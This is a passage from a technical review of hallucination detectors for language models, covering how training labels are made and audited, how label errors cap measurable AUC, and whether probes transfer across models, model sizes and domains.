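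*UHGEval* (2023), a benchmark for Chinese language models, objects more generally to HaDes on the grounds that random alterations produce a different distribution of errors from the one in text that models write freely. Consistent with this, CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on synthetic errors did worse on the errors models actually make.

### Human annotation

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark real answers instead. Six models each responded to 2,965 prompts, giving 17,790 answers. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields and earned $25 an hour. Two of them marked each answer independently, and a third review followed if their markings differed considerably. If each reading took three minutes, which is only a guess, the first two readings would have cost about $44,000.

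The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time at the answer level but only 78.8% of the time at the span level. People evidently find it easier to notice an error than to agree on its exact boundaries. A detector can therefore find the right error and still lose points for marking different boundaries. The agreement rate can't be used as an upper limit on the span F1 of detectors such as LettuceDetect, because agreement rate and F1 are different measures.

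Some RAGTruth labels depend more on the annotation rules than on whether a statement is true, and a detector trained on RAGTruth learns those rules too. If an answer adds that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source doesn't mention it, the label is "hallucinated" even though the statement may be true. Niu and colleagues gave these spans an extra mark so that other researchers can treat them differently. They also decided that an empty field in a business record means "unknown", so an answer that turns a blank entry for outdoor seating into "no outdoor seating" counts as hallucinated.

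Raw agreement rates can be misleading because most tokens are correct, and annotators agree on those easily. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zhou and colleagues reported a kappa of about 0.56 for three bilingual annotators who marked tokens in machine translations. Raw agreement would be higher because it includes agreement by chance. If 15% of tokens are hallucinated, annotators who guess at that rate agree on 74.5% of tokens, and a kappa of 0.56 corresponds to raw agreement of about 89%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the annotators struggled to tell ungrammatical translations from hallucinated ones and to understand the language of patents.

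*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a 14-language competition whose organizers also found high disagreement among annotators and kept it in the labels. They wrote questions about 200 Wikipedia pages, had language models answer them, and selected fluent answers that appeared to contain hallucinations. Every token has a soft label, the share of annotators who marked it as hallucinated, and a hard label, which is 1 if the majority marked it.

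In the invented bridge sentence from earlier, one annotator might mark the made-up designer as "Dahl", another as "Ingrid Dahl", and a third as "to a design by Ingrid Dahl". The soft label is 1 for "Dahl", 0.67 for "Ingrid" and 0.33 for each word in "to a design by". The hard labels mark only "Ingrid Dahl".

Soft labels preserve the uncertainty about boundaries, but a detector trained on them estimates the fraction of annotators who would mark a token, which may differ from the probability that the token is false. This is because cross-entropy on a soft label of 0.33 is lowest when the detector also returns 0.33. An error that only one of three annotators marks gets the same soft label as a correct word that one of them marks by mistake.

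Mu-SHROOM's organizers picked answers that seemed to be wrong, so its data is of little use for estimating how often a detector would raise false alarms on correct answers.

### Votes among critic models

Some Mu-SHROOM teams used language models to imitate the group of human annotators. In *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025) had one model extract suspicious spans and three others vote on them. Their system ranked first in Arabic and Basque and second in German, Swedish and Finnish at reproducing the human labels. A team at Central China Normal University gave several models different roles to simulate a crowd, but left better handling of their disagreements to future work (*CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). Min, Pang and colleagues also used critics to make the TokenHD labels, and gave their votes different weights.

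Voting works well only if the critics make different mistakes. Suppose three critics are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right in

0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 89.6% of cases

If the models always make the same mistakes, the majority is right in only 80% of cases. Language models learn from much of the same web text, so they may all repeat a popular misconception. A unanimous vote then looks like strong evidence for a wrong label.

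### Web-verified labels

A web search can correct a mistake that all the critics share. Obeso and colleagues used web searches to label the long answers on which they trained and tested their probes.

The existing LongFact prompts often produced vague answers, so the researchers first created LongFact++, a larger set of prompts that lead models to give many checkable details. A language model listed 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and wrote 20 questions about each. The researchers added 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for text with references, and 500 questions about landmark American court cases. They avoided less famous cases because models often declined to answer, which left almost nothing to label.

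The models then wrote answers of up to 2,048 tokens. These answers probably contain more invented details than everyday ones, which is useful for training but makes their hallucination rate unrepresentative.

Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, read each prompt and answer. It was instructed to copy out every entity as the shortest possible piece of text, look for evidence, and label the entity "supported", "not supported", or "insufficient information". It was also told to ignore small technicalities and look for things the answering model had "clearly bullshitted". If it could not confirm an obscure detail, it was to choose "insufficient information" rather than guess.

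A program then searched the answer for each extracted span and discarded any without an exact match, because the annotating model can hallucinate too. Obeso and colleagues describe a case in which it flagged the amount that Accel Partners invested in Facebook, although the answer never mentions Accel Partners. Matching removes invented spans, but it can't correct a wrong label on a span that does appear in the answer.

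Finally, Obeso and colleagues merged "not supported" and "insufficient information" into one label, "hallucinated". A true detail that appears only in a printed book or behind a paywall may therefore be labeled hallucinated. A probe trained on these labels could learn to flag obscure details even when they are true, and the comparison by entity type did not rule this out.

Obeso and colleagues consider the process expensive and released the labelled answers for others to reuse. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, reused the prompts but had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label new answers. Gemini first extracted the entities, then judged them with web search in a separate step. The team trained one probe to find entities and another to classify them, and reported that this division was critical for catching enough hallucinations. They also found that the probes'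 probabilities were well calibrated. Since the training labels came from Gemini, a score of 0.7 would mean that Gemini rejects about 70% of such entities, and some of those rejections may be wrong.

### What the audits found

Obeso and colleagues checked their labels in three ways. In the most direct check, a person searched the web for evidence on 50 randomly chosen spans without seeing Claude's labels. The person agreed with Claude on 42 of them (84%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%. The check also covered only spans that Claude had extracted, so it couldn't detect errors in the rest of the text.

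To find those, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in 100 Wikipedia passages. A language model first rewrote the passages as dialogue, so that Claude couldn't rely on having memorized the text, and then changed details such as dates, numbers and the sources of quotations. The researchers recorded each change.

Claude extracted spans that covered 729 of these errors (80.6%) and labelled all 729 as hallucinated. It missed the other 175 because it never extracted them. It also wrongly labelled 15.8% of the entities it extracted from unchanged text as hallucinated.

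These rates may not hold for real answers, partly because the errors were synthetic. Obeso and colleagues point out that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than the details models mention on their own, so the share of true entities with a wrong label could be higher in practice. On the other hand, some of Claude's supposed false alarms may have been correct, because the model that rewrote the passages could have introduced other mistakes, though the researchers didn't observe any.

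For the last check, Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, relabelled 224 test answers. With the new labels, the AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for the 8B model's probe and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the 70B model's probe, so the results depend little on which of the two annotators supplies the test labels. Similar AUCs don't establish that the labels are correct, though, because the two annotators may make the same mistakes, especially since both come from the same company.

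### What a perfect detector would score

Some of these labels are wrong, so even a perfectly accurate detector would have an AUC below 1. We can use the audit to estimate how far below.

Let q be the share of entities labelled hallucinated that really are false, and r the share of entities labelled supported that really are true. To compute the AUC, take one random entity with each label. If the first is false and the second is true, a perfect detector ranks them as the labels require. If both are true or both are false, the ranking is a coin flip. If the first is true and the second is false, the detector ranks them correctly but gets no credit. Adding up these cases gives

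highest AUC = q · r + ½ · [q · (1 − r) + (1 − q) · r] = (q + r) / 2

In the audit, every planted error that Claude extracted got the right label, so r is 1. The 175 errors it never extracted don't enter the calculation, because the AUC covers only labelled entities. If π is the share of extracted entities that are false, then

q = π / (π + 0.158 · (1 − π))

If 250 of 1,000 entities were false, the labels would mark all 250 as hallucinated, along with 15.8% of the 750 true ones, or about 119. Only 68% of the entities labelled hallucinated would be false, and the highest AUC would be (0.68 + 1) / 2, or 0.84.

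The same reasoning gives the highest possible recall at a 10% false positive rate. A perfect detector would flag all the false entities. At a threshold that flags one in ten entities labelled supported, it would also flag about one in ten of the true entities mislabelled as unsupported.

| Entities that are false | Entities labelled hallucinated | Highest AUC | Highest recall at 10% false positives |
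|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 37% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 49% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 58% | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The limit is lower when the model makes few errors, because true entities mislabelled as hallucinations then make up a larger share of everything labelled a hallucination. Better models would therefore be harder to evaluate with this pipeline, even if the pipeline's own error rates stayed the same.

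The calculation assumes that the 15.8% rate from the Wikipedia passages also holds for the models' own answers. It also assumes that Claude never labels a false entity as supported. If Claude did so for 5% of false entities, the highest AUC in the 25% row would fall to 0.82. Finally, it assumes that a true entity's chance of getting the wrong label is unrelated to the detector's score for that entity.

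The human check is roughly consistent with the first two assumptions. Under those assumptions, a person who always finds the truth would disagree with about six of 50 labels if a quarter of the entities are false, and with about four if half are. The actual number was eight, but chance could easily explain the difference.

### What a measured AUC of 0.90 may mean

On LongFact, the LoRA probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.90 and a recall of 0.72 at a false positive rate of 10%. If only a quarter of the entities are false, both figures are higher than a perfect detector should reach, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

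One possibility is that more entities are false. An AUC of 0.90 becomes possible when the share reaches about 39%, which is plausible for prompts that demand obscure details. Another is that Claude mislabels fewer true entities in these answers than in the rewritten Wikipedia passages. In either case, the probe may be more accurate than its score suggests. Suppose half the entities are false and the wrong labels are unrelated to the scores. The measured AUC is then

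measured AUC = q · true AUC + (1 − q) / 2

and a measured 0.90 corresponds to a true AUC of 0.96. Perplexity's AUC of 0.71 on the same model would correspond to 0.74. Random labelling mistakes would thus hide part of the probe's lead over perplexity.

But the annotator's mistakes may follow a pattern that a probe can learn. If Claude tends to label true but obscure details as false, a probe trained on those labels will learn to give such details high hallucination scores. The test labels contain the same mistakes, so repeating them raises the probe's AUC. Suppose a quarter of the entities are false and a detector ranks every false entity above every true one. Its AUC on the test labels is 0.84 if it ranks mislabelled true entities above other true ones half the time, and 0.90 if it does so 69% of the time. A less accurate detector could also reach 0.90 if it reproduced the annotator's mistakes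 more closely.

This would favor the probes over perplexity and entropy, which don't learn from labels. In the test with Claude Opus 4, the probes did slightly better on the new labels, which is some evidence that they hadn't just learned habits peculiar to Claude Sonnet 4. The test can't rule out habits that both models share, such as rejecting whatever a quick search doesn't confirm. A larger set of labels from people with enough time to trace obscure details would better distinguish the two explanations.

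Claude also fails to extract some errors, which makes the probe's recall uncertain. If Claude overlooks one in five false entities in real answers as well, a recall of 72% is measured only on the other 80%. The probe might catch none or all of the overlooked entities, so its recall over all false entities could be anywhere from 58% to 78%.

### Wrong connections between real entities

Entity labels work best when a single name or number is wrong. They work less well for relational errors, where all the entities are real but the text connects them wrongly. An example in the data of Obeso and colleagues is the span "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". If the scientist was elected in 1950, "1946" could be labeled as the error, but if the scientist was never elected, the whole statement is wrong.

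Even when a statement is clearly false, the choice of which word to label as the error can be arbitrary. One HaDes example concerns a Colombian cyclist who raced from 1985 to 1987 and died in April 1992. BERT changed "died" to "born", so "born" is labeled "hallucinated" and the date counts as correct. If a model had written the same sentence from left to right, one could equally treat "born" as correct and the year as the error.

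The same problem occurs when the source is available. In a RAGTruth example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". Both numbers appear in the source, and only their connection to the best pictures is wrong, but the annotators marked the entire phrase, including the numbers.

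Claude often did the same in the web-verified data, although its instructions asked for the shortest span. Only four of the 50 randomly chosen spans that Obeso and colleagues print contain a verb, which names, dates and citations rarely do. One of the four is a long statement about how a company tracks its production costs.

Stretching the span lets the pipeline catch errors that a strict list of entity types would miss, and the span-max rule tolerates the extra words. But token-level F1 would penalize a detector that flags only "1946", and a reader who sees the whole phrase highlighted still has to work out which part is wrong. It is also unclear how many relational errors Claude fails to extract. The planted errors included misattributed quotations, which are relational, but the published recall isn't broken down by kind of error.

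### Answers built from tool output

Some errors, such as omissions, have no token to label. If a weather assistant receives a storm warning but reports only the temperature, nothing in its answer is false. The ToolHACE dataset of Ivanov and colleagues labels omissions only at the level of the whole answer. It labels spans for three other kinds of error: contradictions of a tool's output, additions that the output doesn't support, and offers to do something for which no tool exists.

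Most of the errors in ToolHACE are synthetic, but Ivanov and colleagues often created them by changing the tool's output rather than the answer. In one example, a tool converts a color to the values 184, 147 and 115, and the answer reports them correctly. Replacing the tool's values with 95, 72 and 54 makes all three numbers in the answer wrong. The answer keeps its natural wording, and the program can label exactly the tokens that no longer match. To create unsupported additions, the program deletes some of the tool's values that the answer mentions. For the impossible offers, a language model adds a sentence to the answer.

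With this last method, 99% of the examples with an impossible offer had an answer ending in a question that began "Would you like", so a detector could have found them from that phrase alone. Ivanov and colleagues reworded these endings and added similar offers to correct answers, along with the tools needed to carry them out. A detector could also have used length, since answers with unsupported additions were longer than correct ones and answers with omissions were shorter. To prevent this, the researchers kept the text of these answers and changed the context so that the same words became correct.

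Ten annotators then checked 500 examples. They agreed with 97% of the labels for correct answers and omissions, 96% for contradictions, 93% for unsupported additions and 90% for impossible offers. Most disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether a polite offer of further help counts as an unsupported addition. These rates are higher than the 84% in the web-verified audit, but the annotators had an easier task because they could see the tool's output.

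Three language models also checked the test examples, and the researchers kept those that at least two of them accepted. The published figures for this step are inconsistent. The three models rejected 0.3%, 3.2% and 4% of the examples, so at most 3.5% could have been rejected by two or more, but the filter reportedly removed 9.4%.

To see how realistic the synthetic errors are, Ivanov and colleagues had four open models write 9,163 new answers. Two other language models labelled them, and GPT-4o reviewed the answers that both labelled as hallucinated and some of those they disagreed on. Omissions made up 33% of the errors in these answers, compared with 22% of the synthetic ones, and impossible offers made up 23%, compared with 32%. Ivanov and colleagues consider the two distributions close. But synthetic contradictions could still differ from real ones even if the proportions were identical.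 A model that misreads a tool's output may confuse two similar fields, whereas the program often inserts values from unrelated calls.

The choice of training labels mattered most for contradictions. A LettuceDetect-style encoder had a span F1 of 0.59 on them when trained on ToolHACE but only 0.11 when trained on RAGTruth. On unsupported additions, the scores were much closer, at 0.64 and 0.55. Contradictions are much rarer than unsupported additions in RAGTruth, which may be one reason an encoder trained on it rarely finds them.

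## Do detectors transfer across models and model sizes?

Suppose a company has trained a probe on 25,000 labelled answers and then switches to a new language model. It can avoid labelling everything again in three ways. It can run the new model's text through the old model and keep using the old probe, train a probe on the new model with the old labelled answers, or apply the old probe's weights directly to the new model. Papers describe all three as generalization or transfer across models, but the results differ. The first two have worked with small losses. The old weights have worked only on models closely related to the old one, or with a learned mapping between the two models.

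### Reading text that another model wrote

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of their five models, using only that model's labelled answers, then tested every probe on all five models' answers. The AUC on another model's text was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on same-model text.

Probes on larger models had higher AUCs whichever model wrote the text, and every probe had lower AUCs on text written by larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model writes correct details that a smaller model reading the text doesn't know enough to confirm.

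Both patterns have other possible causes. With identical settings, a larger model gets more adapter parameters, roughly five times as many for Llama-3.3-70B as for Llama-3.1-8B, so the larger readers also had larger probes. The lower AUCs on larger writers could come from the labels. If larger models invent fewer details, true entities wrongly labelled as hallucinated make up a larger share of the "hallucinated" class, which lowers the AUC even a perfect detector could reach.

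Using one model to check another's text also requires an extra forward pass, so a company has to run both models. The checking model processes text from left to right, so it can still score tokens as they appear.

In a newer experiment, *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a detector does worse on a model's answers simply because it wasn't trained on that model's output. Six vision-language models answered the same questions about images, in about ten words on average. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter detector on labelled answers from five of the models. Its word-level F1 averaged 0.70 on those five and was 0.65 on the sixth, Qwen3.5-4B. But GPT-6.1-sol, which they only prompted, dropped by a similar amount, from 0.71 to 0.66. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from Qwen3.5-4B's answers being harder to check. The comparison isn't entirely clean,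 because GPT-6.1-sol also helped label the data.

### Observers that read the source and the answer

*Grounding Probes* builds a detector for text written by other models. An observer model reads a source document, a question and a finished answer in one pass, without generating anything. The detector averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens, standardizes the average and projects it onto 512 principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most. A linear probe uses these 512 numbers to give the whole answer one score, so the method can't locate an error or run during generation. The researchers trained it on 15,090 RAGTruth answers and tested it on 2,700 others, 35% of which contained a hallucination.

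| Observer | AUC, full hidden state | AUC, 512 components | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.851 | 0.879 | 60 ms |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.810 | 0.884 | 119 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.786 | 0.888 | 120 ms |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.801 | 0.894 | 198 ms |

The middle column shows severe overfitting. With all 5,120 numbers of the 14B observer's hidden state, the probe had an AUC of 0.9995 on its training answers but only 0.801 on new ones. Limiting the probe's flexibility matters more than the method used to limit it. Keeping 512 components reduced the gap between training and test AUC to about 0.01 for all four observers. A stronger penalty on large weights, chosen using only the training data, worked slightly better, with AUCs of 0.886 to 0.900 on the full hidden states.

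This control also changes which observer looks best, from the smallest to the largest. All four classifiers in the 512-component column have 513 adjustable numbers, so the larger observers' lead can't come from larger classifiers, as it might in Obeso and colleagues' experiment. However, the lead is only 0.015 for nearly five times as many parameters.

When prompted to say whether any part of the response was unsupported, the same observers had AUCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. The researchers tried only one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap. The encoder LettuceDetect had an AUC of 0.864 on the same answers, and averaging its scores with the 14B probe's raised this to 0.924, evidently because the two make different mistakes.

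#### Does the probe recognize the writer?

The test answers came from six models with very different hallucination rates. A detector can raise its overall AUC just by giving higher scores to answers from the models that hallucinate more. The table therefore shows the 14B observer's AUC separately for each model's answers.

| Writer | Answers with a hallucination | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
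| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |

The average AUC is 0.857, compared with 0.894 when all answers are ranked together, so part of the 0.894 comes from differences between the models that wrote the answers. The two GPT models' answers are the hardest to check, but AUC doesn't fall steadily with size among the three Llama models. Each row is based on 450 answers, and only 42 of GPT-4's contained a hallucination.

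All six writers also appear in the training data. To test an unseen writer, the researchers removed one model's answers from training and kept the number of training examples the same. The AUC hardly changed. But the other five models had answered the same prompts, so the probe's training data still included the source documents. When the researchers removed those prompts too, the AUC fell by 0.003 on average, with changes for individual writers ranging from −0.018 to +0.013. An unfamiliar writer from the same generation of models therefore lowers the AUC by about 0.02 at most.

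#### A small observer at token level

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) uses one model to find the token at which another model's hallucination begins. SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, read answers written by Mistral-7B. Gupta and Buscaldi compared classifiers on SmolLM2's hidden states with the same classifiers on Mistral's own. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to average precision. The best classifier scored 0.242 with SmolLM2's hidden states and 0.221 with Mistral's, while guessing would score 0.005.

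With the two simplest classifiers, Mistral's own states did better, 0.172 to 0.130 and 0.205 to 0.193. These differences may be due to chance, because the test set has only 57 hallucination onsets and the researchers trained each classifier once. Still, the result suggests that a model a quarter the size of the model that wrote the text can detect hallucinations about as well when the source document is in the prompt.

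### Training on another model's labelled answers

Obeso and colleagues trained two probes on Mistral-Small-24B, one with labelled answers from Mistral and the other with labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Their AUCs differed by no more than 0.02. This is plausible because the labels describe the text. If an answer from Llama contains a made-up name for the designer of a bridge, the name is still wrong when Mistral processes the answer, and Mistral computes its own hidden states for the same words.

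Their main results already depend on this kind of reuse. They trained the probes for both Llama models on answers from all five models, so at least 60% of each probe's training examples came from other models. Real errors by another model therefore seem to be a much better substitute for a model's own errors than inserted errors are. In the earlier test on restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on inserted errors did no better than tuned guessing.

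The direct swap covers only one pair of models, though. It doesn't show whether a probe could learn from the errors of a much weaker model, which may be cruder than those of the model it monitors.

### Moving the probe's weights

A probe's weights apply to particular positions in a model's hidden state. The hundredth number in one model's hidden state has no special relation to the hundredth in another's, and the two states may differ in length. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors of wrong answers on one model's hidden states and applied them directly to another's. Across five pairs of models, the AUC was 0.47 to 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

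Replacing the raw states with features based on the distances between tokens' hidden states, weighted toward nearby tokens, raised the AUC to between 0.62 and 0.67. That is still only about as good as perplexity (0.63) and worse than semantic entropy (about 0.75), neither of which needs training.

#### Learning a mapping between two models

A better solution is to translate one model's hidden states into the other's. Shi and colleagues have the old model read the new model's unlabelled answers, which gives two hidden states for each word, u in the new model and z in a compressed version of the old one. They then find the matrix W that minimizes

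Σ ‖W(u − mean u) − (z − mean z)‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the sum runs over all words and the last term discourages large weights. After that, the old model is no longer needed. The detector translates each new hidden state with W and applies the old probe.

They transferred a probe from LLaVA-1.5-7B to other vision-language models in this way. The table compares the transferred probe with similarly designed probes trained on each model's own labels.

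| New model | AUC, moved probe | F1, moved probe | F1, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.907 | 0.530 | 0.552 |
| InternVL2-4B | 0.930 | 0.556 | 0.580 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.921 | 0.472 | 0.531 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.899 | 0.421 | 0.541 |

The transferred probe ranks words well on every model tested, but its F1 on GLM is 0.12 lower than that of GLM's own probe. The threshold may explain part of this gap, because it was set on LLaVA, which hallucinates 16% of its words, whereas GLM hallucinates 6%. If so, resetting the threshold on a small labelled sample from the new model could recover some of the loss.

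Mappings have worked less well on trivia questions. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learned mappings between seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, letting each layer of one model draw on several layers of the other. Hallucination probes reused through these mappings had average AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69. By comparison, the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues had an AUC of 0.92 on Llama-3.1-8B's trivia answers, though on an easier selection of questions. One possible reason for the weaker results is that Sudakov and colleagues fitted the mappings to the last token of about a thousand general instructions, while Shi and colleagues used every word of answers like those in the test. With either method, each pair of models needs its own mapping.

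#### Later versions of the same model

Fine-tuning changes a model much less than training a new one from scratch, so a probe is more likely to keep working after fine-tuning. The most direct evidence concerns probes for harmful requests rather than hallucinations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained such probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It then applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each base model. The reasoning models had been trained on another model's written reasoning.

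In the successor models, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC on the main test set changed by at most 0.027 and fell by at most 0.011. A probe's score is w · h + b, so the score does not change when the hidden state h moves perpendicular to w. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was movement of this kind.

The false positive rate at a fixed threshold was less stable. On a second test set, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound alarming. On the reasoning models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68%. A team that updates its model should therefore measure the false positive rate again, even if the AUC has not dropped.

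Further training can also change how a model represents truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes generalize between ordinary falsehoods and sycophantic lies, told to please the user, much better in base models than in chat models. This is a reason not to assume that hallucination probes always keep working after further training, though the study didn't move such probes between versions. Even a change in numerical precision can matter. *Grounding Probes* reports that the AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when an observer was accidentally loaded in a different precision from the one used in training. Transfer also matters when a probe's score is used as a training reward, because the model changes as it learns.

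### A mark of invention or a gap in the reader's knowledge?

A probe could work on another model's text for two reasons. Invented details may have something in common, such as slightly too generic names, that shows up in the hidden states of any good model that reads them. Obeso and colleagues lean towards this explanation and conclude that their probes mostly capture features of factuality that don't depend on the model. Alternatively, the probe may detect which facts the reading model hasn't learned. It would still transfer, because models trained on much of the same web text lack many of the same facts.

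The small losses between models from different companies could mean that invented text carries a general mark, but they could also arise because the models lack the same knowledge. The effects of size favor the second explanation, since larger readers know more and larger writers mention more that a small reader has never learned. TokenHD's poor result on Gemini's solutions, which hardly improved after training on more of those solutions, also favors it. But a larger reader might also be better at noticing a subtle mark, and differences in adapter size and label quality may have affected the results. The RAGTruth experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, because there the reader can compare the answer with a document.

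A third possibility is that the detectors learned the annotator's mistakes. Claude labelled all five models' answers for Obeso and colleagues, so if it tended to reject true but obscure details, a detector that learned to do the same would appear to transfer across models.

The explanations differ on true details that the reader model doesn't know. A probe that detects invention should give these details low scores, while one that detects ignorance should give them high scores. To test this, one could collect obscure facts that the reader can't recall, along with correct answers from another model that mention them. One could then fine-tune a copy of the reader on half of these facts and use the same frozen probe to score the answers on both the original and the copy. If the probe detects ignorance, scores should fall for the facts the copy has learned and stay the same for the others. If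 it detects invention, scores should stay the same for both halves, because the text is identical. A change in scores for the untaught half would indicate that fine-tuning had disturbed the probe.

Whether detectors transfer matters most when the model reading the text is weaker than the model that wrote it. If probes detect a general sign of fabrication, a small open model could monitor a much stronger one with little compute. If they instead detect gaps in the reading model's own knowledge, the small model would flag many true statements because it hadn't learned them.

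### What remains unknown about the strongest models

Obeso and colleagues use five models from 2024 and early 2025, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The observer models in *Grounding Probes* have at most 14 billion parameters, and its test answers were written by models from 2023. Shi and colleagues use some newer models to write answers, but these are small, and they use GPT-6.1-sol only as an annotator and a reader. None of these experiments tests a detector on long answers by the strongest models of 2026.

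Most of those models are closed, so outsiders would need an open model as the reader. That reader would usually have less knowledge than the writer, and that is when the two explanations make different predictions. Errors would also be rarer. In *Grounding Probes*, about one in ten answers from the two GPT models contained a hallucination. The 14B observer's F1 on those two models was only about 0.40 at the default threshold, compared with 0.76 over all six writers.

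## Do detectors transfer across domains and kinds of error?

A detector can also fail when the model stays the same but the questions change. A probe trained on biographies and court cases may have to score an answer about drug doses, or a mathematical solution whose error is a faulty step rather than an invented name. Labelling thousands of new answers for every subject would be expensive, so a detector's usefulness depends on how well what it learned from the old answers applies to new ones.

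Obeso and colleagues lean towards the view that detectors learn a broad signal of correctness, because their probes also worked on medical and mathematical questions from datasets not used in training. The opposing view is that detectors learn cues tied to one subject or format, or simply react to how rare a name is. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) supports this view with classifiers that did well on their own task but little better than guessing on others.

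### Medical questions and mathematics

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 conversations between a model and laypeople or health professionals. Obeso and colleagues left out multi-turn conversations, non-English texts and refusals, and tested each Llama model's probes on 1,500 of the rest. Claude labelled the entities using web search, as it had for the training data. They also used 500 competition problems from MATH. The table gives AUCs, and its last two columns show the best result among perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy.

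| Test data | Linear, 8B | LoRA, 8B | Linear, 70B | LoRA, 70B | Best uncertainty score, 8B | Best uncertainty score, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| HealthBench | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, while the uncertainty scores got worse. Recall at a 10% false positive rate also held up, at 0.71 for the 70B model's LoRA probe. But the probes' training data, LongFact++, already included medical topics. The HealthBench results therefore show that the probes can handle new prompts from a different kind of user, but are weaker evidence about subjects missing from the training data.

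MATH is further from the training data because its errors are mostly faulty steps, whereas the detectors learned from names, dates and citations. A language model judged only whether each final answer was right, and the detector's score for a solution was its highest token score. The 70B model's probes did surprisingly well, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88. On the 8B model, however, semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe (0.852 to 0.845).

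Taking the highest score tends to give long solutions higher scores, as it does with long spans. If harder problems lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes, length alone raises a detector's AUC. Perplexity and entropy had the same advantage and reached AUCs of only 0.69 to 0.78, so length probably doesn't explain the whole result. The AUC doesn't measure whether the high scores fall on the faulty steps. TokenHD, trained on token labels in mathematics, kept its F1 on physics and finance but lost much of it on code.

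### From long answers to short ones, and back

Obeso and colleagues measured transfer with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, training some only on long answers and others only on trivia. On trivia, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower than those trained on trivia. On long answers, the probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers. Training on more trivia questions improved the trivia-trained probes, but the gap remained at every training-set size. The TriviaQA results in the table don't measure transfer, because they come from other probes whose training data included trivia questions.

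The weaker transfer from trivia to long answers is inconvenient because trivia labels are easy to get. A program can compare each trivia answer with an answer key, whereas labelling a long answer requires a web search for every entity. Obeso and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences in the data, but their experiment doesn't separate the effects of those differences. The training sets had the same number of answers, but a trivia answer has one labelled entity and a long answer has many. The long answers also contain more types of detail, and the trivia set contains no borderline questions.

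Probes trained on long answers also do well on trivia questions, which is some evidence that they haven't just learned Claude's labelling mistakes. The trivia labels come from an answer key, so imitating those mistakes wouldn't help. Favouring well-known facts still could, since the questions that a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure things.

### Classifiers that fail outside their own task

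Vaddi and Vaddi studied "hallucination neurons", a small set of units in a model's feed-forward networks whose activity predicts wrong answers. Earlier research had found them using trivia questions. For each neuron j, they computed

cⱼ = aⱼ · ‖wⱼ‖

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation and ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of the weight vector through which it affects the hidden state. A linear classifier then used these values to predict whether an answer was wrong. Its training included a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so only a few neurons remained.

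A separate classifier was trained on each of six datasets and tested on all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The datasets cover trivia, legal rulings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgments and security flaws in code. The table gives the AUC averaged over the five models.

| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
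| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Morals | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
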